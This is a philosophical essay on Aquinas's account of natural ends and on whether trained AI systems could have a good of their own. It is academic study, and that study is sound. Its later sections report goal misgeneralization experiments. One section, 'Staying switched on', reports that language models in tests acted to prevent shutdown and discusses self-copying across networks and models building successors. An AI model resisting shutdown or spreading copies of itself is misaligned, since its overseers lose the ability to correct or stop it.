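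Aristotle then says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature. Aquinas takes him to mean that nature and art differ only in that nature is a source inside the thing and art is a source outside it.

Aristotle imagines wood that already has the art of shipbuilding, without asking how it got there. Aquinas adds someone who put it there. He calls nature a divine art in things, by which they move to a definite end, as if a shipwright could give timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship. His Latin word for how God gave things this art is *indita*, "put into", which Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, translates as "implanted". The translation in *The Principles of Natural Science* has "impressed", which may suggest only a mark on the surface.

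Aquinas imagines a shipyard where the planks would go on forming themselves into a ship after the shipwright went home. In an ordinary shipyard, the hull stops growing when he leaves. The plan comes from the shipwright in both cases, but only in the imagined one do the timbers themselves tend toward the form of a ship.

Barnes thinks that Aquinas was reconciling two claims that seem opposed. The first is that natures act toward definite ends through principles inside them, and the second is that things without knowledge need direction from outside. Aquinas fits the first claim into the second, holding that God directs natures by giving them the principles from which they act.

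Scholars dispute whether this is still Aristotle's view. Barnes reports Monte Johnson's complaint that the scholastics, and Aquinas in particular, changed ends from a way of explaining nature into a way of proving that God exists. Barnes replies that such proofs are a tiny part of what Aquinas wrote about ends, and that Aquinas still used ends to explain natural events. The reply seems fair, since Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that leaves are there to shelter the fruit. But the shipwright is Aquinas's addition, and a reader can accept Aristotle's remark about the wood without the shipwright. Feser (2010), who accepts the Fifth Way, similarly concedes that ends in nature do not directly entail an ordering mind, and that a Thomist needs further argument to infer one.

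### Feser and Gaine on God as an artificer

Feser nevertheless objects to comparing God with a craftsman. He mainly criticizes William Paley, an English clergyman who argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that the parts of an eye, like those of a watch, must have had a designer. He also opposes the modern intelligent design movement. Feser (2011) says that its dispute with Thomists comes down to whether it is useful to think of organisms as artifacts.

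He thinks it isn't, for the reason he illustrates with the vine and the hammock. The metal parts of a watch tend to conduct electricity and to bend, but they don't tend to tell the time. Modeling a horse on a watch therefore suggests that the horse's parts have no tendency of their own to work together as a horse.

Feser (2014) adds that substances are more fundamental than artifacts. There could perhaps be a world of substances without artifacts, but not a world of only accidental arrangements, presumably because there would be nothing to arrange. He concludes that it is a deep mistake to model the world on an artifact and God on its artificer. The argument works against the view that everything is an artifact, but it doesn't show that horses are not artifacts. The elements could be the only substances, and horses could be arrangements of them, much as Antiphon supposed. To rule that out,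 Feser needs the separate argument that a horse has a substantial form.

The exchange with Simon Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Oxford, began with a paper by Feser on a different subject. Its thesis, as Feser (2017) summarizes it in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, is that notions such as information and software apply to brains and genomes only if an Aristotelian philosophy of nature is correct. Near the end of the paper, he infers that because natural objects are not a kind of artifact, "God's relationship to them is not that of an artificer."

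Gaine replies in *God is an Artificer* that Aquinas never denied that God is an artificer and often called him one. In the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas compares God's relation to creatures with an artificer's relation to artifacts, and says that natural things are in a way God's own artifacts. Gaine also cites the Letter to the Hebrews and the Wisdom of Solomon, which use the Greek word for a craftsman, *technites*, for God and for divine Wisdom.

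Aquinas also used the comparison philosophically, to say that God creates by intellect and will. A craftsman works from an idea and could have made something else or nothing, whereas fire has to heat whatever is near it. If Feser gave up the comparison altogether, he would need another way to make this point.

Gaine accepts that the comparison between God and a human craftsman has limits. A craftsman gives an accidental form to existing material, whereas God starts with nothing and gives a thing its whole being, including its substantial form. Gaine thinks God's making is still art, but more powerful than human art. A maker who can give substantial forms can give intrinsic ends, so an oak can be a divine artifact and still have an end of its own.

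Much of the disagreement is over the word "artifact". Feser is right that oaks are not God's artifacts if an artifact must be made by arranging existing materials, because God did not make the first natural things from anything that already existed. But Gaine counts anything a maker produces through skill as an artifact, and in that sense he is right that oaks are God's artifacts. Gaine suggests that Feser may only need to clarify his conclusion.

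They agree on nearly everything else. Both think that oaks have substantial forms and intrinsic ends and that hammocks do not, and both reject the argument that treats an organism as a clever arrangement of parts. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser holds that the divine intellect is the ultimate source of natural things' ends and that their substantial forms are the proximate source.

Gaine's usage makes it plainer than Feser's that if a bed has no end of its own, this must be because of what the carpenter gave or failed to give the wood, not because the bed had a maker.

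### Where an end comes from and where it is

The objection conflates the question of who or what gave a thing a tendency with the question of whether that tendency now belongs to the thing's own form or only to somebody's plans for it.

| Tendency or use | Where it came from | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| An arrow's flight toward a target | The archer | In the archer's aim |
| A bed's use for sleeping | The carpenter and the sleeper | In their purposes |
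| A foal's growth into a horse | Its parents and, for Aquinas, God | In the foal |
| The imaginary timbers' movement into a ship | The shipwright | In the timbers |

All four came from outside, but that does not settle where any of them is now. The foal shows that this distinction between origin and present location was not invented to serve theology. The foal got its form from a mare and a stallion, but nobody concludes that its growth is really their activity.

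The objection would also apply to human beings. Aquinas holds that every creature has received its nature from God, so if an end that came from outside could not be a thing's own, only God would have ends of his own. Someone might accept that conclusion, but it would remove the contrast between beds and people as well as the one between beds and oaks.

Kronen and Menssen raise the difficulty from the opposite direction. If water is good for a plant because of what the plant is, God seems to have nothing left to do. A mind could no more make water good for plants than it could make a valid rule of logic valid. They answer that nobody has to make it true that roses are flowers, but why any roses exist is a further question. On this view, God is responsible for the existence of things with such natures, not for what would suit those natures. They then argue that only a designing mind could bring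 form and matter together. A reader who rejects that argument must give up Kronen and Menssen's case for God, but can still hold that the plant has an end of its own.

### What the distinction leaves unresolved

Aquinas thinks God keeps things in existence as well as creating them. An arrow flies on after the archer has put down his bow, but on this view an oak would not last an instant without God. So the oak depends on God far more than the arrow depends on the archer. If a thing's own tendencies are those that continue without outside help, the oak has no tendencies of its own.

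This is awkward because Aquinas himself applied a similar test to the borrowed heat of hot water. A better test is whether the thing could lose the tendency and remain what it is. The arrow's motion toward the target is borrowed by this test, since an arrow in a quiver is still an arrow, just as water that has cooled is still water. An oak can stop growing in winter, but it can't lose the tendencies it has as an oak and still be one. If God withdrew his support, the oak and its tendency to grow would both cease to exist.

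A second difficulty is that God has purposes for things beyond their own good. In a passage from the *Summa* that Weigel quotes, Aquinas says that each creature exists for its own activity and perfection, but also that less noble creatures exist for nobler ones (grass for sheep, for example, and sheep for people), all creatures for the perfection of the universe, and the universe for God.

The objection is right about some of these further ends. A sheep grows, grazes and runs from wolves, but nothing in it tends toward being eaten. That end is extrinsic in origin and in location, as being a hammock is for Tarzan's vines. Weigel says that Aquinas saw no conflict in principle between a thing's own good and the larger plan. Aquinas remarked that lions could not live if no animals were killed, but the plan doesn't make being eaten good for the sheep.

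An oak deprived of water sends its roots deeper and drops its leaves, while a blunt saw does nothing about its teeth. An observer can therefore identify the oak's good from what the oak does, without knowing what God intended. This is a reply to a critic who may still suspect that an oak's "own good" is only God's specification for oaks, as sharpness is a toolmaker's specification for saws. Kronen and Menssen would reply that God cannot decide that oaks do better without water. But a toolmaker can't decide that a ripsaw rips better without teeth either. Each can only make something else, so their reply doesn't distinguish oaks from saws.

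All of this assumes that an oak is one substance with a form of its own. Anyone who thinks it is an arrangement of atoms will say that its tendencies are in the oak only as cutting is in a knife. The distinction between origin and location therefore shows that Aquinas's account is consistent and that God's making does not take away an end the oak would otherwise have, but it is not evidence that the oak has an end.

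### What human makers can give

Aquinas's "as if" leaves open whether shipwrights merely lack the skill to make timbers that could form themselves into a ship, or whether no human could make them. His other remarks suggest that the answer depends on the kind of making.

No creature can create from nothing, including the tree that produced an oak. Kronen and Menssen explain that for Aquinas creatures can't cause the very being of anything, but they can introduce a new form, substantial or accidental, into existing matter. Horses introduce a new substantial form whenever they have foals, so the fact that only God creates doesn't show that people can't give a thing an intrinsic end.

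Aquinas also says that whatever human beings imprint on natural things is outside the nature of those things. Yet his examples of bread and artificially produced frogs show that human skill can sometimes produce a thing with a nature of its own. The two positions are consistent if "imprint" refers to changing a thing that remains what it was, as ordinary ship's timber does. On Aquinas's account of substantial form, even the most skilled shipwright could not give planks a second nature while they remained planks.

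This complicates the image of the timbers. If the planks stayed wood, their new power would be an accident, like the magnetism of a compass needle. For the power to be a nature in the full sense, the planks would have to stop being wood and become a new kind of thing that grows into ships. On Aquinas's account, God does not face this problem, because he does not add the nature of an oak to an oak-shaped thing that already existed.

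When people instead use natural powers to produce something new, Aquinas gives no reason in principle why it could not have an end of its own. The limits are what people know how to do and what the material can become. Farmers have long bred mules to carry loads. They choose the mare and the donkey, and the mule would not exist without their plans, but it eats and heals for its own sake. A defender of Aquinas can fairly say that the farmer did not implant these tendencies, since the parents' bodies produced them, but he would have to say the same of the biologist and the frog.

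Manufactured people are a more extreme case. Feser (2015) discusses the replicants of the film *Blade Runner*, humanlike beings that a corporation builds from biological and mechanical parts. Barham had suggested that Aristotle's four causes are easier to identify in replicants than in human beings, with the corporation as the efficient cause and its design as the formal one. Feser thinks they are easier to identify in human beings. On the principles above, whether a replicant had a good of its own would depend on whether its materials had become a single living thing or were still separate components, not on the corporation's design.

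A genetic engineer could even come close to Aristotle's ship by altering a tree so that its trunk, and those of its seedlings, grew into the shape of a hull without pruning or a frame. The plan would have come from the engineer, but the tendency would be in the tree, so Aristotle would have to say that the hull came about by nature. Yet the hull might be bad for the tree, as the flat face is for the bulldog, because rain would collect in the hollow and rot the wood. The tendency's end would then be good only for people who wanted boats.

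## Whether training gives a machine an inclination of its own

The engineer who grew a hull would begin with a living tree, which already has ends, whereas people who train a machine begin with chips and a program and change a set of numbers.

### Adjusting a number

A learning system computes its output from its input and from stored numbers, which engineers call parameters. The trainers supply a measure of error, a formula whose value is high when the output is far from what they want. The training procedure then changes each parameter slightly, in whichever direction reduces the error:

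new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient of the error

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the parameter rises. The rule lowers the parameter if the gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative. The trainers choose the step size, which controls how far the parameter moves each time.

Suppose a system has a single parameter, *p*, and its error is (*p* − 2)². The error is zero when *p* is 2, and the gradient is 2(*p* − 2). With a step size of 0.25 and a starting value of 0, three steps go as follows.

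| Step | *p* before | Gradient | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.75 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 2. Large systems have billions of parameters, and their trainers use refined versions of the rule, but the principle is the same. In reinforcement learning, the trainers replace the error with a reward, which is only a number, like the score in a game, and the procedure moves the parameters in the direction that raises it.

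If the trainer stops after three steps, *p* stays at 1.75. It doesn't continue toward 2, and if someone resets it to 0, nothing in the system brings it back. The movement toward low error therefore belongs to the training procedure and not to the trained system. A trained system has a fixed set of numbers and whatever behaviour follows from them, though people sometimes say it "wants" a low error or a high reward.

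Some systems continue training while people use them. If someone reset *p* in such a system, the training procedure would move it back toward 2, which looks more like a tree growing new wood around a wound. But the procedure would reduce the error under any formula someone wrote, including one that gave the lowest error when the machine overheated.

### The stone and the arrow

There is a good case that a trained system belongs with Aquinas's stone, which falls by its own inclination, and not with the arrow, which moves only because an archer shoots it.

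1. Before training, the parameters are usually random, and the system does nothing in particular.
2. Training changes something in the system, and the change lasts after the trainers have gone.
3. The system's behaviour then follows from what training changed, even in situations that no trainer foresaw.
4. In *Question Twenty-Two*, Aquinas calls an inclination natural if the thing has acquired from its director "some form by which such an inclination belongs to it".
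5. So the trained system's inclination is natural.

A trained program is a better candidate for having an inclination of its own than the arrow's feathers or the magnetized needle. A program that has learned to find the exit of a maze can do so in mazes it was not trained on, and it goes around if someone blocks a corridor. A compass needle only turns one way, and a falling stone that lands on a ledge stays there. If the stone's fall is regular enough to count as an inclination of its own, the program's behaviour seems to be too.

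The Thomist replies that the trainers have only arranged materials that were already complete. The parameters are patterns of electric charge in memory chips, and the silicon remains silicon throughout training. An engineer can overwrite the parameters in seconds, and the same chips will then translate French. Aquinas held that a stone could not lose its heaviness and remain a stone, so the Thomist regards the stone's inclination as natural and the chips' as imposed from outside.

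A critic might answer that the trained program can't lose its parameters and remain the same program, but the same is true of a saw and its teeth.

The reply is also weak because it shows only that the trained form is an accident, and an accident can ground a lasting tendency, as it does in a compass needle. People, too, acquire accidents through training, and we count the resulting inclinations as theirs.

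### Pianists and sheepdogs

Aquinas classes habits as qualities, which makes them accidents, and he thinks people acquire many of them by repeating the same acts. A pianist who practises scales for a year gains a disposition that she keeps after her teacher leaves. She was a complete human being before her first lesson, so her skill is an accident added to a complete substance, much as the parameters were added to complete silicon. Yet we still attribute the inclination to play to her rather than to her teacher.

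So the Thomist can't argue that an inclination is borrowed merely because it depends on an accident of something already complete. He can argue that a habit perfects a substance by developing powers it already has, toward an end it already has. The pianist could already hear and move her fingers, and practice makes her better at something that has a place in a human life. Anything that training perfects in this way is hard to find in the machine. The silicon is no better off holding parameters that produce good chess than parameters that produce bad chess.

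Bad habits also suggest a difference between people and trained machines. Smoking harms a smoker even if she has no wish to stop, because she has a good of her own that smoking damages. If a machine's parameters make it play chess badly, its owner is disappointed, but it is not clear that anything else is worse off.

Training with rewards resembles the training of animals more than it resembles piano lessons. Aquinas allowed that animals trained by people have habits in a limited sense, because they can't choose whether to use them. A shepherd who feeds a young dog whenever it circles the sheep gives it a lasting inclination that serves him. But this works only because food is already good for the dog, and he would get a different dog if he replaced the food with blows. A machine's trainers could put a minus sign in front of every reward, call the results penalties, and have the procedure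 make them as small as possible, and they would get exactly the same machine.

This is a good answer to the comparison with habits, but it depends on the assumption that the machine has no good of its own for training to serve. The Thomist therefore can't also use it as a reason to believe that the machine has no such good.

### Coins, cheese and crosses

Thomists infer that an artifact that knows nothing gets its end from the people who make or use it. Researchers have trained systems that reliably head for something neither their makers nor their users wanted. In what they call goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

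Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents (programs that choose actions) on simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, usually passing the coin on the way.

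In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that this may not be enough elsewhere. In one of their three test environments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Under standard training, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere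 in at least about 10 percent of the training levels. In an environment where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

Part of the reason is that always going to the corner lowers the agent's average score very little. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the best average score may never correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best score and train on them more often. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese even when only 1 percent of the original levels had it away from the corner.

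Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such unintended tendencies follow any pattern. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, for 108 agents in all. Afterwards they put two objects in the maze together and recorded which one the agent reached first, repeating this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. The training had not determined these choices, so they might have been haphazard.

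The researchers used three quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, like a chess rating, and then predicted the agent's choices in the remaining quarter. Across a larger set of nearly 300 agents, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73 percent of the time, excluding near-ties.

Although nobody had planned it, the agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while the one trained on a red diamond went for red things more than for diamonds. When Brown and Young fitted a simple model to the agents' choices, the cross shape had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and the diamond shape 3.5. They attributed these differences largely to the design of the network. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to survive the second. A version of the model that included both stages predicted the preferred object 88 percent of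 the time, compared with 77 percent for a version that included only the last stage. These were small agents in simple mazes, all with one network design, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

Training can have unintended effects on a language model too, at least when researchers prepare the model for it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer under two names. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The reward didn't target refusals, but it favoured answering as Alice, who refused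 questions labelled B. Because the researchers had planted both patterns, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Whose end is the corner?

The trainers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese, but it heads for the corner. If the corner is not the trainers' end, it might seem, by elimination, to be the machine's own.

But it could be nobody's end. Aristotle's toy wagon ran in a circle when a child pushed it. The child was not aiming at that circle, and it would be odd to conclude that the wagon was.

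The mouse does differ from the wagon, because it finds the corner from many starting points and around many arrangements of walls. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to measure this difference. They compare how well a system's movements fit the hypothesis that it is seeking a goal and the hypothesis that it is merely following a routine. In a simple grid, a system that reliably went to the wrong place was given a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking. One that had memorized a route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, was given 0.07. This is a reasonable way to tell a misdirected skill from a breakdown, but a guided missile would presumably pass the test too, and few people think the missile benefits from hitting its target.

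A Thomist can concede that the tendency toward the corner is now in the machine, wherever it came from. But reaching the corner does not preserve or complete the mouse program. It doesn't help the trainers either, whereas the tree that grows into a hull at least benefits people who want boats.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) is about how to interpret the internal states of AI systems, which requires some account of what those states are for. It considers several possible sources of a system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes its own survival, or the combination of the system and the people around it. None of these makes the corner the program's purpose. The designers intended the cheese as the goal, reaching the corner doesn't help the program survive, and the people and program together do worse when it heads for the corner. We could also say that a system's end is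 whatever it reliably brings about, but then running in circles would be the wagon's end after all.

It is also hard to say exactly what a misdirected agent is heading for. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of CoinRun levels passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. A separate part of the system, which estimates future rewards, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A single reward had therefore produced two different tendencies, neither toward the coin. The estimates guide only the training, so the finished agent was not pulled in two directions. Still, observers had described the agent as heading for "the end of the level", and that description turned out to be slightly wrong.

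Aquinas says in *Question Twenty-Two* that whatever is directed by another is inclined to what the director intends, as an arrow goes to the archer's target. He uses this to argue that natural things tend to what God intends. If the trainers direct the mouse, it is also a counterexample to this claim. The obvious reply is that human directors make mistakes, as when an archer shoots a bent arrow and misses, and God does not.

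That reply protects the argument about God, but it concedes that trainers can give a machine a form without knowing what inclination will follow. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Trainers who only watch a mouse find cheese can't tell which goal they have produced until someone moves the cheese. A carpenter, by contrast, knows what shape he is giving a bed. Aquinas's remark that the forms of artifacts come from the craftsman's idea is therefore not quite true of trained machines, whose makers have an idea only of the procedure and the result they hope for. Older crafts also produce features that their makers didn't plan, such as some of the cracks in a pot's glaze, but those cracks are not the pot's end.

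### The machine as an instrument

Some Thomists would say that a trained machine is simply an instrument. Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, applies to machine learning the scholastic notion of an instrumental cause, which acts only because an agent moves it to act. Davison accepts that instruments let people do things they otherwise could not, but he gives the primary role to the makers and users. On this view, someone who uses a model to translate a letter is the main cause of the translation, as a carpenter is the main cause of the sawing.

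In his discussion of the sacraments in the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas says that an axe cuts because of its own sharpness but makes a bed only as the instrument of a craft. So an instrument can contribute something of its own, which the user directs to a further result. Here Aquinas attributes more to artifacts than he did in his article on amulets, where he denied that shape is a source of action.

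An instrument can spoil the work through its own contribution and still be an instrument. A saw whose teeth lean to one side will drift from the line, but the carpenter is still the one sawing. So the fact that the mouse misses the cheese does not show that it is more than an instrument.

The phrase "only because an agent moves it" is hard to apply to the mouse program, which keeps running after the person who started it leaves. If starting the program counts as moving it, then a horse is an instrument of whoever opens the stable door. If the agent has to keep moving it, then the program stops being an instrument as soon as the person leaves.

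A Thomist could avoid both results by saying that a thing is an instrument when it acts to serve somebody's purpose. This definition covers the program and excludes the escaped horse. But it also covers a horse pulling a plough, which has a good of its own. A machine can fairly be called an instrument in this sense, but that doesn't show that it has no end besides those of the people it serves.

### Staying switched on

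Staying in existence looks much more like pursuing one's own good than reaching a corner does. In some tests, language models have acted to prevent people from shutting them down.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains how a machine might do this even if all its ends come from outside. He treats AI systems as complex artifacts and relies on what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity, or what must be in place for a given end to come about. A house, for example, needs bricks and beams. Nothing in wood is directed toward sleep, but once somebody wants a bed, the bed has to be stable and roughly level.

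Suppose a grower sets a machine to keep a greenhouse watered for a year. If the machine is off in July, the tomatoes will die, so staying on is necessary for the task even though the grower never mentioned it. Fourie concludes that tendencies such as self-preservation are features of complex artifacts for people to manage, not faults they can eliminate. One of his suggestions is to shorten the period over which a system plans, because running tomorrow does little to help a machine complete a ten-minute task today.

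He allows that similar behaviour can arise by coincidence. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. A language model might likewise resist shutdown because its training text contained stories about machines that did, not because its task required it.

The argument from hypothetical necessity has a gap, because a thing can need something without doing anything to get it, as a house needs bricks. The greenhouse machine will protect its power supply only if training has favoured such actions, or if the machine can make and carry out plans. Fourie does mention learned behaviour, so he can fill the gap. But then the necessity explains why training would tend to favour self-preservation, while the machine actually preserves itself because of the training.

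This differs from the tendency to preserve itself that Aquinas ascribes to everything that exists. An oak doesn't keep itself alive in order to complete some task. But a machine that stays on for the sake of the tomatoes has the same reason to shut off if the grower buys a better machine and wants the old one out of the way.

Living things do sometimes give up their lives for something else. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. But unlike the machine, which puts tomatoes ahead of its own survival, the salmon die for their own reproduction.

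The contrast is clear as long as a machine drops a means when the end no longer requires it, but a trained system may not do so. The agent in the game with chests went on collecting keys after they had stopped being useful. Brown and Young found that preferences from one stage of training could survive a later stage with a different goal. Neither experiment was about self-preservation, but a machine might similarly learn to keep itself running for the sake of a task and then continue to do so after the task was gone. Hypothetical necessity would explain how that tendency began, but not what end it now served.

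This would be a much harder case for the Thomist than the mouse. He could no longer say that the tendency has nothing to do with preserving the machine, so he would have to deny that the machine is a single thing that can be preserved.

### Copies and successors

If someone buried a computer, the case would corrode and nothing would grow. But Antiphon supposed that his rotting wood acquires the power to sprout, so a fair version of the test would also give the computer electricity and a network connection.

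According to Fourie, researchers who evaluate AI systems already consider a system's ability to copy itself and spread across networks dangerous. If a model copied its parameters to another computer, their arrangement would arrive there without any of the original silicon. The reverse happens with Antiphon's buried bed, where the wood comes up without the arrangement. Aristotle answered Antiphon that a man's form is his nature because man is born from man, and by that reasoning the arrangement in the model looks like a nature too.

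The 96 retrained copies in Brown and Young's 2026 experiment resembled offspring in one respect, because they tended to keep preferences from the original agents. But the researchers did the copying, and the original agents contributed no more to it than a bed does when a carpenter measures it to build another.

A model that ran the copying itself would contribute more. But computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s. A worm can be a fairly short program, and hardly anyone would say it has a nature. So regularly passing on a form, which looked like good evidence that horses have a nature, can't be enough by itself to show that something has one.

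The Thomist can explain the difference by what happens to the material. A mare's body turns grass into a foal, whereas a computer worm only changes the charges in the memory of a computer that people have already built, and the silicon remains silicon. Each copy of the worm is therefore an accidental form in complete materials, just like the original, and no amount of copying turns that arrangement into a nature.

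Models can also help to build successors, for instance by writing the code that trains them. This resembles carpentry more than birth. A horse passes its own form to its foal, whereas a model that writes training code works toward something that may differ from it in size, design and abilities. A model that wrote all of the code for its successor would be no closer to passing Antiphon's test than one that wrote half, because it would still be building the successor rather than passing on its own form.

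A long line of such machines, each setting the goals of the next, would cause the Thomist a different problem, because he would have to trace those goals back to whoever started the line. That works if each machine passes on what those people wanted. But if the first machine had learned to head for the corner, it might train all the others to do the same, and the goal would then be traced back to people who had wanted the machine to head for the cheese.

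## What a machine would need to have a good of its own

On Thomist principles, a machine that is only an arrangement of complete materials has no good of its own, even if it has lasting tendencies that its trainers never wanted. A Thomist who thought it did have one would have to show that the machine is more than such an arrangement. Most Thomists who write about artificial intelligence (AI) deny that it is, though they are usually addressing a different question, whether machines think.

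### Feser, Tabaczek and Lazzari on machines

Feser criticizes AI in *Immortal Souls* (2024) as part of a long argument that the intellect is immaterial. In a blog post, Feser (2026) defines intelligence as the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. Skill with language and mathematics follows from these capacities but is distinct from them. On this definition, a machine's fluent conversation is at best a sign of intelligence.

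Feser's argument about computers borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A thought about the Eiffel Tower is about the tower in its own right, whereas the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about it only because English speakers use those words that way. Feser likens thoughts to natural substances and sentences to artifacts, and he groups computers with sentences. He also argues that physical facts alone never settle what a thought or an utterance means, and concludes that thought is not physical.

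Even if computers don't understand what they print, it doesn't follow that they have no good of their own. Tarzan's liana vine has no thoughts, and Feser still says it has ends of its own. He denies such ends to computers because their form is accidental, and that doesn't depend on whether they understand anything.

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI*, asks whether a machine could acquire virtues. He begins with a thin definition of a virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power, and one that makes the agent more perfect. He imagines a program that corrects spelling from a dictionary and then, unprompted, starts looking for words the dictionary lacks and recognizing irregular verbs. The program seems to have acquired something like a virtue. He thinks human virtues are different because they perfect an intellect and will that depend on an immaterial soul. He would still allow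 a kind of "machine prudence", for instance in a system that chooses treatments to suit an individual patient.

Even the thin definition assumes what is in dispute, because it uses the words "more perfect." Adding verbs to a spelling program makes it better for people who write, just as sharpening a saw makes it better for people who saw. The change would perfect the program itself only if the program already had a good of its own.

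Tabaczek comes closer to the question of ends in two other places. He says that if an appetite is only an inclination to what accords with a thing's nature, one could attribute appetites to inanimate objects, including AI. But in a footnote he rejects the idea that the new dispositions of trained systems might be rudimentary ends of their own, because engineers introduced the purposes from which these dispositions derive and because AI systems are aggregates with only accidental unity. The first reason proves little, since farmers breed mules for their own purposes and mules still have ends of their own. The second matters more, because if an AI system is only an aggregate, it is hard to see what nature it has for an appetite to accord with.

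He also calls the goal-directedness of AI "teleonomy", to distinguish it from that of living things. The biologist Ernst Mayr used this word for behaviour that a program directs. Mayr had organisms in mind, and he thought their genes made them purposive in just the way a programmed computer is. Because the word applies to both, using it doesn't by itself distinguish AI from living things.

Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers*, first builds a case that chatbots have souls. Aquinas held that someone who grasps what a dog is in general, and not just this dog, grasps something immaterial, which requires an immaterial power. Some modern Thomists take ordinary sentences such as "the book is blue" as the sign of this power, because these sentences apply a general idea to a particular thing. Chatbots produce such sentences too, so by this reasoning they would also have the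 power.

Lazzari replies that chatbots only appear to apply general ideas. Aquinas held that people abstract these ideas from particular things they have perceived. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller similarly argued that a system trained only on text learns which words go together, but not what they are about. In their example, a system is trained on English text and separate, unlabelled photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. The system can't answer because nothing in its training connected the words with the pictures.

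That example is out of date, because developers now routinely train systems on pictures paired with descriptions, and such systems can count jumping dogs. Lazzari's more durable reply is that calculating which parts of a picture go with which words is different from grasping a whole. He also quotes the philosopher Gyula Klima, who argues that a computer processes everything in matter, so whatever is general in its output comes from the concepts of the people who use it. No improvement in chatbots would answer Klima's argument. But he assumes that a computer has only its matter to work with, which believers in machine souls deny.

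### Two Vatican documents

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture, states that AI can perform tasks but does not have "the ability to think". It contrasts a person's intelligence, which develops through a body, feelings and dealings with other people, with AI, which has no body and learns from recorded data. It also describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, likewise opens by claiming that artificial intelligence depends on natural intelligence.

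None of this settles whether a machine could have a good. An oak has a good though it doesn't think, and so does a laboratory frog, though it is in some sense a product of human intelligence. A passage reprinted in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) is more relevant. In it, the offices quote the Book of Wisdom, which contrasts a man, who has life, with the idols he makes, which never have. They quote it to warn people against worshipping AI, and the verse is about statues. Still, a Thomist who agreed that no machine will ever be alive would have ruled out the most promising way for a machine to have a good.

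Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in an encyclical, a formal papal letter, which he signed on 15 May 2026 (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In the main passage, quoted in the essay *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences and no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He says that what people call their learning is statistical adaptation, which "does not imply inner growth".

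Leo's point about growth is the one that bears on ends. Aquinas holds that an oak has a good although it feels nothing, so a machine's lack of joy and pain would not by itself keep it from having one. But an oak grows by a power of its own. Leo doesn't present his remark as a proof, and he warns in the same document that statements about AI can quickly become outdated.

### Four ways to say yes

A Thomist could grant a machine a good of its own without giving up his principles if the machine met one of the conditions below. The last column gives the closest present case, though some of these are not very close.

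| Reason for saying yes | What the machine would need | Closest present case |
|---|---|---|
| It has new powers as a whole | A power that its parts and their arrangement cannot explain | Abilities that appear as language models get larger |
| It came about as bread does | Ingredients that become one new substance by their own powers | A quantum computer, while its parts share one state |
| It is alive | The power to move, build and maintain itself | Swimming clumps of frog cells |
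| It apprehends | Real perception or understanding | Systems trained on images and text |

### New powers

Lazzari notes that some abilities of chatbots appeared fairly suddenly as developers made the models larger, without changing the training method. He imagines a defender of chatbots who uses Stump's view that new powers are a sign of a new substantial form. On this argument, perhaps the system has become a new kind of thing, because the whole system can say that a book is blue and no transistor can.

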